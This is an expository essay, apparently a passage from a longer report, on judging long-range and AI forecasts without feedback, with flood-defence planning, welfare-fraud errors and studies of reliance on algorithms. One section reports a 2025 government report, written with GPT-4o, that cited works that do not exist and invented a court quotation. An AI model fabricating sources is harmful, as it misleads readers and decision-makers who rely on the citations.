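The 0.92 correlation is the highest of 40 in the paper and the only one above 0.9. The number of forecasters was small. Strong models may also simply be better at both logic and forecasting. Errors on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with forecasting accuracy, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets of questions. The combined consistency score predicted accuracy only a little better than the exam did.

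Paleka and colleagues also tried forcing a model to be consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini related questions, worked out the trader's best prices and used those as the new forecasts. The model became more consistent on the checks the program used, but it did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had also got mixed results when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering. Serious negation failures fell from 11% to 3%, but the model contradicted itself more often on reworded questions.

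*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that improved both the consistency and the accuracy of forecasts. GPT-5.1 answered each question along with several related ones. A smaller model then read all the answers and the reasoning behind them, and revised the forecasts. This reduced contradictions by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

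The comparisons in the same paper show where the improvement came from. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent numbers, without looking at the reasoning, improved the score by only 2.8%. Removing the reasoning from the full method reduced its gain to 2.7%. A language model without the special training removed every contradiction but made the forecasts 4% less accurate. Paleka and colleagues' conclusion therefore still partly holds, because making the numbers agree does little by itself. A contradiction is useful mainly because it prompts a person or model to re-examine the reasoning. Averaging ten GPT-5.1 answers to the same question improved the score by 6.6%, which is most of the full method's gain.

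Yuan and colleagues trained the smaller model on questions with known outcomes and tested it on questions released between May and July 2026. Nobody has shown that training a model this way also improves its forecasts for 2060.

### Consistent and wrong

Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question passes the negation and expected-evidence checks. A forecaster can also pass all ten checks with answers that look thoughtful. Suppose a second flood model gives a 1% chance that the ice sheet will weaken, a 60% chance of the large rise if it does and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Its other forecasts are consistent with these: a 2.6% overall chance of a large rise, a 97.4% chance of a smaller one, and a 0.6% chance of both a weakened ice sheet and a large rise.

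If the evidence supports 20%, a forecast of 2.6% would lead the city to build the low wall, because 2.6% is below the 7.5% threshold. The low wall's expected cost would be twice that of the high one. The first model contradicted itself by giving both 20% and 25%, but both figures are above the threshold, so either would have led the city to build the high wall, which is the right choice. If that model's answers had ranged from 3% to 25% depending on the wording, the planners would have had no usable forecast.

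An accurate system can also contradict itself. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, on positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. In 0.6% of 200,000 positions, its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A failed check shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one or how accurate the other answers are.

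### Testing on the past

Back-testing checks long-range forecasts against outcomes that are already known. The planners could give a model only the information available in 1990, ask it for the sea level in 2025, and score its answer for accuracy against tide-gauge readings. The test depends on the answer being absent from the model's training data, but a language model trained on internet text has probably been exposed to it.

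A small leak of answers can badly distort a model's score. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters still led the best models on ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points earlier in 2026, and Grok 4.20 had scored 0.102. If a model with that score had known the answers to one question in six, its average would have fallen by 0.017, and it would have appeared to match the superforecasters without forecasting any better.

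When a model is tested on past events, the answers can leak to it in several ways. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a web search for "January 6th" restricted to pages from 2020, before the attack on the US Capitol on that date in 2021. The results still had an unusually strong connection with American politics. The paper also warns that models sometimes know about events after their official training cutoff. Telling a model to forget what it knows doesn't solve this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which models given that instruction did not behave like models that had never had the knowledge. Forecasting companies rerun their systems on snapshots of old data, which limit what the system can look up but don't remove what the underlying model learned in training.

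Even the choice of question can leak the answer, because someone who writes questions about the past from news reports will tend to ask about things that happened. When Paleka and colleagues generated questions from articles, they had another model swap in different people, places or companies so that the answer wouldn't nearly always be "yes".

A cleaner solution is to train a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913. The researchers measured the model's surprisal, or how improbable it rated a text, on descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Surprisal was higher for events after 1913, as expected, while a modern model's surprisal stayed comparatively flat across the whole period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists similar projects, including a family of models with a separate cutoff for each year from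 1999 to 2024. A researcher could run a 25-year test in an afternoon by asking the 1999 model about 2024.

The result would apply to the 1999 model, though, not to the much more capable one that the planners use. TypewriterLM was trained on only 54 billion words and word fragments, because little digitised text survives from its period. Nobody can rebuild a 2026 model as it would have been without the last thirty years of text. A small model's size may be the reason it forecasts badly over 25 years.

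Old human forecasts avoid leakage, since the people who made them couldn't have known the outcome. But Muehlhauser (2019, *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*) looked for such forecasts and learned little from them. Many were too vague to score, few came with a stated level of confidence, and some were about things that nobody could now check.

Back-testing also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the planners' original worry about the ice sheets.

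### Short-term questions about a long-term outcome

The planners could instead ask about something that should happen before the forecast's date if the forecast is right. Suppose glaciologists think that a particular ice shelf has a 60% chance of breaking up by 2032 if the sea is heading for the large rise, and a 20% chance otherwise. In 2032, the planners could check whether the shelf has broken up and use the result, along with these two probabilities, to revise their current forecast.

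If the shelf breaks up, the odds of the large rise triple, and its probability goes from 20% to 43%. If the shelf holds, the odds halve and the probability falls to 11%. Weighted by their likelihood, the two results average 20%, as the expected-evidence rule requires. Although the indicator changes the forecast substantially, both probabilities are above 7.5%, so the city should build the high wall either way and would gain nothing for this decision by waiting until 2032.

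The test depends on the assumed link between the indicator and the outcome. If the ice shelf is equally likely to break up in either case, watching it provides no information about 2060. The 60% and 20% are themselves long-range judgements, and the planners have no more feedback on them than on the original forecast.

Researchers also use short-term questions to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's mind. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the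 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. This result gave no reason to prefer either group's long-run forecasts.

A short-term question can help test rival long-range forecasts only if the two groups of forecasters answer it differently. The most useful questions are therefore the ones on which the groups disagree most, and these may be hard to find when the dispute is about what happens after 2040.

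Short-term success could even favour people who are worse at long-range forecasting. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of the rule that things change more slowly than you think. A forecaster who follows it will do well over a few months but may do badly over decades, as slow changes add up.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

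When no outcome is available, a researcher can still reward forecasters for predicting one another. Karger and co-workers proposed a method for this in 2021, called reciprocal scoring. Researchers split skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. If that median is 20%, someone who predicted 18% scores better than someone who predicted 10%. Researchers can score the predictions the same day, even for a question about 2060 or one that nobody will ever be able to answer.

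Forecasters can be scored on how closely they predict another group's forecast. The idea is that if they can't coordinate, each will expect the others to study the evidence carefully, and will study it carefully too in order to predict their answer. This works only if the best-informed view is also the one that people expect others to reach. A glaciologist who has unpublished data that supports 40%, but expects the other group to say 20%, will get a better score by answering 20%. The method therefore rewards forecasters for finding out what other skilled people know, but penalises them for answering from evidence the others lack.

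The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, tries to reward that extra knowledge. Each person gives their own answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(its actual share ÷ its predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

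Suppose 40% of glaciologists say that the ice sheet will fail by 2060, but the group predicted that only 25% would say so. The answer "fail" scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or 0.47, while "hold" scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or −0.22, although it is the majority view. This pattern could arise if some glaciologists have seen worrying data and know that most of their colleagues haven't. They say "fail" but predict that most others will say "hold", while those who haven't seen the data expect almost everyone to say "hold".

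Prelec proved that when enough people take part, each does best by answering honestly if the others do too. The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same background beliefs and treats their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Even when those assumptions hold, the method guarantees only an honest answer. If no glaciologist has data that would show the ice sheet is failing, none can honestly report it, and the scores won't reveal what the whole profession has missed.

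Scoring AI models against each other is riskier because their errors are correlated. Guo's four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of World Cup matches. If several flood models all wrongly put the chance of a large rise at 3%, they could predict each other's answers almost perfectly and get excellent reciprocal scores.

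## How can a decision be corrected while the truth is still unknown?

Even a forecast that passes every available test may be wrong, so planners have to act on numbers they can't confirm. They can choose a plan that is easy to change and watch for signs that it needs changing. Sea defences mostly need this kind of correction. But a flexible plan doesn't help people whom an earlier decision has already harmed, such as those wrongly accused of welfare fraud. The organisation has to find them, reopen their cases and undo what it can.

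### Choosing a wall without trusting the forecast

Suppose a small town near the city could build a small wall, a large one, or an extendable one on wide foundations that costs $20 million now and $12 million more if the sea rises fast. The table gives the total cost of each option, including flood damage, in millions of dollars, using invented figures. An AI tool estimates an 80% chance that the sea will rise slowly.

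| | Cost if slow | Cost if fast | Expected cost at 80% slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small wall | 10 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Large wall | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Extendable wall | 20 | 32 | 22.4 | 10 |

The small wall has the lowest expected cost, but not by much. If *p* is the true probability of a slow rise, the small wall beats the extendable one only when

10*p* + 60(1 − *p*) < 20*p* + 32(1 − *p*),

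which means *p* must be above 28 ÷ 38, or about 74%. If the tool has overstated the probability by seven percentage points, the town should build the extendable wall. The large wall is best only if a slow rise is less than about 17% likely.

The last column of the table uses regret, the difference between what a plan costs and what the best plan would have cost in the same future. If the sea rises fast, the small wall costs 60 when the large one would have cost 30, so its regret is 30. Under the minimax-regret rule, the town chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the extendable wall. The town can do this without estimating how likely each future is.

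A more cautious rule is to pick the plan with the lowest worst-case cost. Under this rule, the town would build the large wall, which costs $2 million less than the extendable one if the rise is fast but $10 million more if it is slow. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of economic models of climate change, concludes that choosing by the worst case is often too conservative.

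### Stress-testing a plan

Robust decision making extends the comparison from two futures to hundreds or thousands. As Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, analysts using it don't start from a single best estimate of the future. They proceed roughly as follows:

1. With the people who have a stake in the decision, they list the goals, the possible plans and the quantities nobody is sure of.
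2. They run a computer model of each plan under many combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a promising plan fails.
4. They change the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again.

Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes this as stress-testing, and its aim as better decisions, whether or not the predictions improve.

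The town can stress-test its choice of the small wall by hand. Suppose the tool's 80% is exactly right, but the town has underestimated flood damage. The small wall costs 10 to build, so the table implies damage of 50 in a fast rise. If the damage would be more than 62, the extendable wall has the lower expected cost. An error of about a quarter in the damage estimate would therefore change the decision even if the forecast were perfect. The town can check the damage estimate this month by sending a surveyor to value the buildings behind the wall, whereas it can't check the forecast for decades.

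### What robustness costs, and what it can hide

A robust plan costs more when the forecast is right. If a slow rise really is 80% likely, the extendable wall costs $2.4 million more on average than the small one, and at 95% it costs $8.1 million more. At 50% it saves $9 million. A government that paid the extra on every project would have less to spend elsewhere, so it should have some reason to distrust the forecast before paying.

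A decision theorist could put that distrust into the calculation. Suppose the planners think there is a 70% chance that the tool's figure of 80% is right and a 30% chance that the evidence supports only 50%. Their probability of a slow rise is then (0.7 × 80%) + (0.3 × 50%), or 71%. Since this is below 74%, the extendable wall has the lowest expected cost. The planners would make the same choice under the minimax-regret rule, but this way anyone could see and dispute the judgement behind it.

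Using the minimax-regret rule also involves judgements, though they are harder to see. The rule leaves out any future the analyst did not include, and it gives a far-fetched future as much weight as a likely one. The result can also depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes moving the harbour district uphill for $45 million, and the national government would refund $40 million of that if the rise is fast. The lowest possible cost in a fast rise is now $5 million, and the largest regrets become $55 million for the small wall, $25 million for the large one, $27 million for the extendable one and $35 million for moving. The rule now favours the large wall, although nothing about the walls has changed.

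Leaving out probabilities can also have large consequences for policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across several economic models without saying how likely each is to be right, and concludes that a robust policy would cut emissions faster. People who disagree can reasonably question the researchers' choice of models.

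The best argument for these methods is that people facing deep uncertainty may agree on a plan even when they disagree about the probabilities. Residents who think a slow rise is 50% likely and residents who think it is 70% likely should both want the extendable wall. Minimax regret is a good way to find such a plan, but a weak reason to choose it when the probabilities people believe would favour a different one.

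### Signposts and triggers

The extendable wall is a good choice only if the town raises it in time. Planners call this kind of plan an adaptive pathway. It has a first step, later steps prepared in advance, and a rule for when to take them. Haasnoot and colleagues (2019) recommend starting with low-regret steps that keep later options open.

The rule relies on signposts, which are observable quantities chosen in advance. A change in a signpost shows that the plan's assumptions may be failing. A trigger is the signpost value at which the next step begins. It must leave enough time to finish the work before the existing defences become inadequate.

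Suppose the town's signpost is the average rate of sea-level rise over ten years. The true rate is 4 millimetres a year in a slow future and 10 in a fast one, but natural variation adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 to the measured rate. With a trigger of 7 millimetres a year, the town would extend the wall unnecessarily in about 7% of slow futures and extend it too late in about 7% of fast ones. Lowering the trigger to 6 would raise the share of unnecessary extensions to about 16% and reduce the share of late ones to about 2%.

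A false alarm costs $12 million, the price of the extension. If a delay causes $40 million of flood damage, the trigger with the lowest expected cost is about 7.1 millimetres when a slow rise is 80% likely, and about 6.2 when it is 50% likely. So the town needs at least a rough probability to choose the trigger, though it could choose its wall without agreeing on one.

Possible delay also weakens the case for the extendable wall. If the town would act too late in more than 45% of fast futures, the wall's average cost in those futures would exceed 50 and its regret would exceed 20, making the large wall the minimax-regret choice.

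Real triggers may be about that unreliable. Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, designed a set for the New Zealand coast. They wanted communities to act before floods that now have a 1% chance of happening in any year start happening five times a decade. Large floods are too rare to give much warning, so they proposed counting smaller ones:

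| | Five floods in ten years of a size that now has an annual chance of | Median start of the ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Early signal: start planning | 18% | 2030 |
| Trigger: start the next step | 5% | 2043 |
| Threshold to avoid | 1% | 2054 |

Stephens and colleagues had 80% confidence that the early signal would come before the threshold, but only 50% confidence that the trigger would. A more sensitive trigger would be safer, but it might come decades too early. They therefore suggest adding social and economic signposts, such as insurers withdrawing cover. Each coast also needs its own signal and trigger values. At Zanzibar, where storms add little to the tides, a small rise in sea level makes flooding much more frequent, and the signals designed for New Zealand would leave too little time to act.

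Large storm surges make a much worse signpost. Ceres, Forest and Keller (2017), in *Understanding the detectability of potential changes to the 100-year peak storm surge*, simulated 200-year records for the southern tip of Manhattan. In the main simulations, the surge with a 1% annual chance grew by a metre a century. The best statistical methods needed 90 to 120 years to detect this growth in half of the records, depending on how the storms changed. Many early detections reversed in later decades. In one test with a lenient standard of proof, one method wrongly showed a decrease in about 40% of records after 50 years and correctly showed an increase in about 20%. If a city waited for this trigger, its wall could wear out before the change was detected.

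### London's adaptive plan

London has followed an adaptive flood plan since 2012. It covers the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that close against high water, and 330 kilometres of walls and embankments. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the plan's ten-year monitoring review, describes ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, closures of the Barrier and attitudes to flood risk. The agency checks the indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. It has already set how high it will raise the walls, and changes only the dates for raising them.

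The first full review changed several of these dates, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls upstream of the Barrier by | 2065 | 2050 |
| Raise walls downstream by | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time needed to plan the downstream work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier by | 2050 | 2040 |
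| Have the upgrade or replacement working by | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency also reopened a nearly settled choice about the Barrier. The 2012 plan favoured two options, but the review found that others were now close to them in value, so the agency kept them all open. It also corrected its estimate of the tidal habitat the estuary would lose by 2105, from 1,200 hectares to 598.

The agency changed the upstream deadline by 15 years because of higher projections of sea-level rise, a higher estimate of present high tides and a new computer simulation, not because of a clear trend in the Barrier's use. Brand and Haigh explain in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* that the simulation included tidal cycles, storm surges and river flows as well as sea level. The agency wants closures to average no more than 50 a year, because the gates need time for maintenance. Up to 2020, only three years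 had more than ten closures, and the agency found no statistically significant increase. London therefore revised its plan mainly by replacing an old forecast with a better one, decades before the old one could be checked against events.

The agency also had to avoid a false alarm. The Barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013. Carbon Brief's *Risk and uncertainty* (2014) reports that 38 of the first 43 closures were to reduce river flooding during an exceptionally wet winter, and five were because of the tide. The agency recorded the reason for each closure, so it could avoid mistaking the total for proof that the sea was rising far faster than the plan assumed. The agency's limit is also an average, so one bad year doesn't exceed it.

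One of the plan's signposts is the accuracy of the agency's short-term tide forecasts. The plan assumes that by 2040 the agency will be able to forecast every high tide to within 20 centimetres, which would let it avoid closing the Barrier as a precaution. In the five years before the 2021 review, nearly all forecasts were that accurate. If the remaining forecasts don't improve, the agency may have to raise the upstream walls sooner. An organisation could do the same with an AI tool by writing down how accurate the tool's short-term forecasts need to be and what will happen if they fall short.

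The plan may still prove too slow. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to Greenwich Wire (2026), the officials said the gates were closing more often than expected. The IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted*, which covers the same report, gives a replacement cost of at least £20 billion. The 2012 plan allowed 20 years between choosing an option and having it working, and the 2023 plan allows 30. To have a replacement working by 2050–2060, the decision would have to be made between 2020 and 2040, so the 2040 deadline could be too late.

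Waiting can also tie up land that others want. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that until the agency chooses an option, it needs rights to the land for all of them, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. The agency has identified two possible areas for a new barrier, of 4 and 7 square kilometres.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

An agency can move a deadline for a wall before the old one has harmed anyone, but two welfare agencies discovered their errors after they had taken people's money. Both used automated systems that applied fixed rules, which many people wouldn't call AI, but reopening the decisions would have raised much the same problems with a language model.

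In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraudulent claims. It compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. In some cases, it spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who had worked for six weeks and then lost the job appeared to have been earning while claiming benefits. The system sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they didn't reply within ten days, it could record a finding of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect the debt.

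This went on for nearly two years, until August 2015. Lawyers for unemployed workers found many clients who had done nothing wrong, and a group of the lawyers sued the agency in federal court. Journalists and the state's auditor also investigated. When the agency rechecked 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone, it withdrew 93% of them. The agency completed its review in 2017 and found that 85% of about 40,000 such cases were wrong. Of about 22,600 cases in which an employee had played some part, 44% were wrong, a lower rate but still far too high to justify the penalties.

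The state refunded about $21 million that the agency had seized, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. The refunds could not undo the bankruptcies and lost homes that some people had already suffered.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 to November 2019, in a scheme known as Robodebt, it estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging the annual income in their tax records. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000. The department asked people to explain such differences, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and demanded repayment if they couldn't.

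People who had received these demands began publicising them in late 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings in a higher forum, where a decision would have been public, and kept using the method on everyone else. The scheme's main method ended only after Deanna Amato, with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, took her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for her debt.

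In 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. A class action led to further compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

The government could make the refunds without finding out what each person had earned in each fortnight. Some people had probably received too much in benefits, but averaging couldn't show which ones, so the department had no right to keep the money. An organisation can therefore correct a decision while the truth is still unknown by asking whether the evidence it relied on was good enough to justify what it did. That standard suits penalties, where the accuser has to prove the case. It gives less guidance on whether to approve a loan or build a flood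 wall, where refusing may do as much harm as going ahead.

### A government report with invented sources

A smaller Australian case from 2025 did involve generative AI. The government had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Soon after the government published the report, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in Amato's case.

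In October the government published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, and the firm agreed to repay part of its fee. The correction took only a few months because the report was public and an expert could look up its sources. The firm and the government maintained that the recommendations did not need to change. Rudge objected that readers could no longer trust recommendations based on such work. The recommendations may still have been sound, but replacing false references with real ones doesn't establish that. Someone would have to check whether each recommendation followed from real evidence.

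### What an organisation needs to reopen a decision

Someone who wants to recheck an old decision needs to know what went into it. De-Arteaga and colleagues could identify which risk scores in Allegheny County had been wrong because they could recalculate what the model should have shown. With a language model, an organisation needs to keep the exact question, any documents it supplied, the answer, and the tool's version and settings. It can't rely on asking again later, because the same model may answer differently and the supplier may have withdrawn it. If the organisation discovers a fault in one version, it can also use these records to find everyone that version affected, including people who never complained.

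It also needs a record of why it made the decision, including any doubts. Hill points out that a long report can bury doubts as easily as a short summary can omit them. The Robodebt proposal that ministers approved in 2015 omitted a crucial doubt. It said that no change in the law was necessary, although government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind would need one. The small town could record that it chose the small wall because it believed that a slow rise was about 80% likely and that a fast one would cause about $50 million of damage. A later council could then check both beliefs against new evidence.

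People need a way to challenge decisions that affect them, and they can do so only if they know that a decision was made and what it was based on. Many people in Michigan never saw the questionnaire. Appeals are also a misleading measure of how often a system is wrong, because the decisions people appeal are not a representative sample. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 2,000 are wrong. If 5% of the wrongly treated people appeal and 90% of them win, the agency reverses only 90 decisions, or fewer than 1%. If 1% of the other 8,000 people also appeal and lose, half of all appeals succeed. A manager who saw only the 90 reversals would think the system was working well, but the success rate should prompt a random audit of the decisions nobody appealed.

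Finally, somebody must have the power to stop the system. Carney could cancel the debts of people whose appeals he heard, but he couldn't stop the department from issuing new ones. An organisation can set a trigger for its own decisions, as flood planners do. For example, it could require a named official to suspend a tool if people win more than a fifth of their appeals in any month, and to stop seizing wages until staff have rechecked the cases. Such a rule will sometimes suspend a good tool, especially when few people appeal, and the delay will cost money. In Australia, a rule that treated Carney's rulings as a reason to stop could have ended the use of averaging more than two years earlier.

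## Does missing feedback make people rely on AI more or less?

Missing feedback can lead people to rely on AI too much or too little, depending on their first impressions and on what they use as evidence instead. When users get no evidence of a tool's mistakes, they tend to keep their initial opinion of it. A rule that suspends a tool when too many appeals succeed also depends on feedback, because it works only if people appeal.

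### How first impressions last

Suppose a planner thinks that a tool is right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen it give eight right answers in ten. A simple model of learning adds these imagined answers to the real ones:

estimated accuracy = (8 + right answers seen) ÷ (10 + answers seen).

If the tool is right only half the time, and she sees the outcomes of 20 cases, ten of which it got wrong, her estimate falls to 18 ÷ 30, or 60%. If she sees no outcomes, her estimate stays at 80%. If she counts agreement with her own opinion as success, and the tool makes enough of the same mistakes to agree with her in 18 of 20 cases, her estimate rises to 26 ÷ 30, or 87%.

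A sceptical colleague might have the opposite problem. He starts out believing his tool is right 40% of the time, as if he had seen it give four right answers in ten. The tool is actually right 90% of the time, and it agrees with him in 12 of 20 cases.

| What the person sees | Planner's estimate (tool is right 50% of the time) | Colleague's estimate (tool is right 90% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
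| 20 outcomes | 60% | 73% |
| Nothing | 80% | 40% |
| 20 agreements or disagreements | 87% | 53% |

Suppose each expects to be right 70% of the time unaided and follows the tool only if it seems more accurate than that. If they see outcomes, the planner stops following her bad tool and the colleague starts following his good one. Neither changes without outcomes, and judging a tool by how often it agrees with them doesn't help either.

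Firmly held beliefs change slowly even when feedback is available. If the planner's 80% estimate carried as much weight as 100 observed answers instead of ten, the same 20 outcomes would lower it only to 75%.

The model fits the experiments in which people had no feedback. Students in Jones and colleagues' study ignored the chatbot's track record when they couldn't see the right answers, and Lu and Yin's participants relied more on an AI that agreed with them. But the model also implies that feedback brings reliance on a tool closer to the level its accuracy justifies, and that often doesn't happen.

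### Seeing a tool make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had seen a statistical model's results were less willing to use it. In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how real business students had ranked among their classmates. Some first saw 15 of the model's results, some saw 15 of their own, some saw both, and a control group saw none. All then chose whether their pay for predictions about ten more students would depend on the model's predictions or their own.

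People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it, although its forecasts were more accurate. Among people who saw both sets of results, the model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentile points on average and the participants' by about 27. Seeing their own mistakes didn't make people less likely to rely on their own judgement. The pattern held when people chose between the model and another participant, and when they forecast air travel, a task in which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better.

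In these studies, people without feedback relied more on the algorithm, and were right to. It was still reasonable for people who saw feedback to lose some confidence in the model. In the first study, a prediction earned money only if it came within five percentile points of the truth. The model's predictions were that close about 18% of the time, and participants' about 14%. Suppose someone expected the model to be that close half the time, and was as sure of this as if they had already seen five successes in ten predictions. After seeing three successes in 15 more, they should lower their estimate to (5 + 3) ÷ (10 + 15), or 32%. But switching to their own forecasts was a mistake, because those were even less accurate.

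According to Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, Dietvorst later suggested that people do this because they treat human judgement as the default. In his view, they ask whether an algorithm meets some performance target, when they should ask whether it does better than a person.

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, add another explanation, based on nine studies with 4,820 people. They found that people care more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about an equal difference between two bad forecasts. Suppose, for example, that how bad an error feels is proportional to its square root. A model that always misses by 4 centimetres then feels worse (2) than a person who is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 centimetres the other half (about 1.6 on average), even though the person's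 average error is larger, at 5 centimetres.

The less predictable the outcome, the less often any method gets it exactly right. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes studies in which participants chose their own forecasts more often as uncertainty rose, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They thought they were more likely than the algorithm to give a near-perfect answer. Many questions without feedback are also hard to predict, so people may reject a good tool for the flood wall before they have seen it make a mistake.

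Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that tests have not always supported the common view that people distrust algorithms. People did prefer their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to an algorithm's, but those are matters of taste. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

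### When feedback increases reliance

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which feedback had the opposite effect. The 1,511 participants estimated how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They then saw an AI model's estimate for each couple and could revise their own. After each revision, half the participants learned the actual outcome. Some also saw charts showing which facts about the couples had influenced the model.

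People who received feedback moved further towards the model's estimates, by about 0.3 standard deviations in each experiment. The charts had no reliable effect. Accuracy improved less than reliance did. It rose by about 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment, and the improvement in the other could be due to chance.

Feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of revisions that went past the model's estimate rose from 8.5% to 21.3%. An example is someone moving from 40% to 75% after seeing the model's estimate of 60%. The share that moved away from the model's estimate rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. When following the model had made someone's answer worse, that person relied on it less for the next couple of answers. People without feedback didn't react this way because they couldn't tell when the advice had made their answers worse.

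Ahn and colleagues argue that both kinds of extreme reaction reduced the benefit of the advice. Their evidence on overshooting is weaker than it looks, because their main measure of accuracy was the absolute distance between the estimate and the outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule. If an event is 70% likely, an estimate of 70% misses by 0.42 on average, while an estimate of 100% misses by only 0.30. By this measure moderate overshooting helped, and the benefit peaked when people moved about twice the distance to the model's estimate.

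Feedback probably raised reliance here but lowered it in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues because the feedback here was more favorable. The speed-dating model was right about 79% of the time on a yes-or-no question, while the admissions model missed its narrow target more than four times in five. People could also follow the speed-dating model part of the way, whereas the admissions officers had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. The simple model of learning explains why feedback can raise or lower reliance, depending on whether the tool does better or worse than people expected. It doesn't explain why people forgave their own mistakes more easily than the algorithm's.

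### Slow learning and borrowed beliefs

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how quickly people revise their beliefs about a tool. In the study, 240 American adults, recruited online, worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks of ten questions each. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. For each question, participants either let the assistant answer or answered themselves. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of getting the next one right.

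The researchers also asked people what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. They used the responses to work out how firmly each person held their starting belief, and therefore how far it should move under the learning formula. On average, people's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. At that rate, the planner's 20 outcomes would lower her estimate from 80% to about 70% instead of 60%, and she would still think the tool was as good as she was. So people can overrely on a bad tool for some time even when they see every outcome.

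People who trusted automation more in general began a task with higher estimates of the assistant's accuracy, by about 8 percentage points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale. Feedback would gradually reduce these differences, but people who never saw an outcome would have no reason to revise their initial estimates.

People also carried beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next. If one person finished a task with an estimate of the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher than another's, their estimate at the start of the next task tended to be 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who ended the picture questions with an estimate of 85% would start the grammar task with an estimate roughly 12 to 17 points higher than someone who ended at 45%, although the assistant was usually wrong about grammar.

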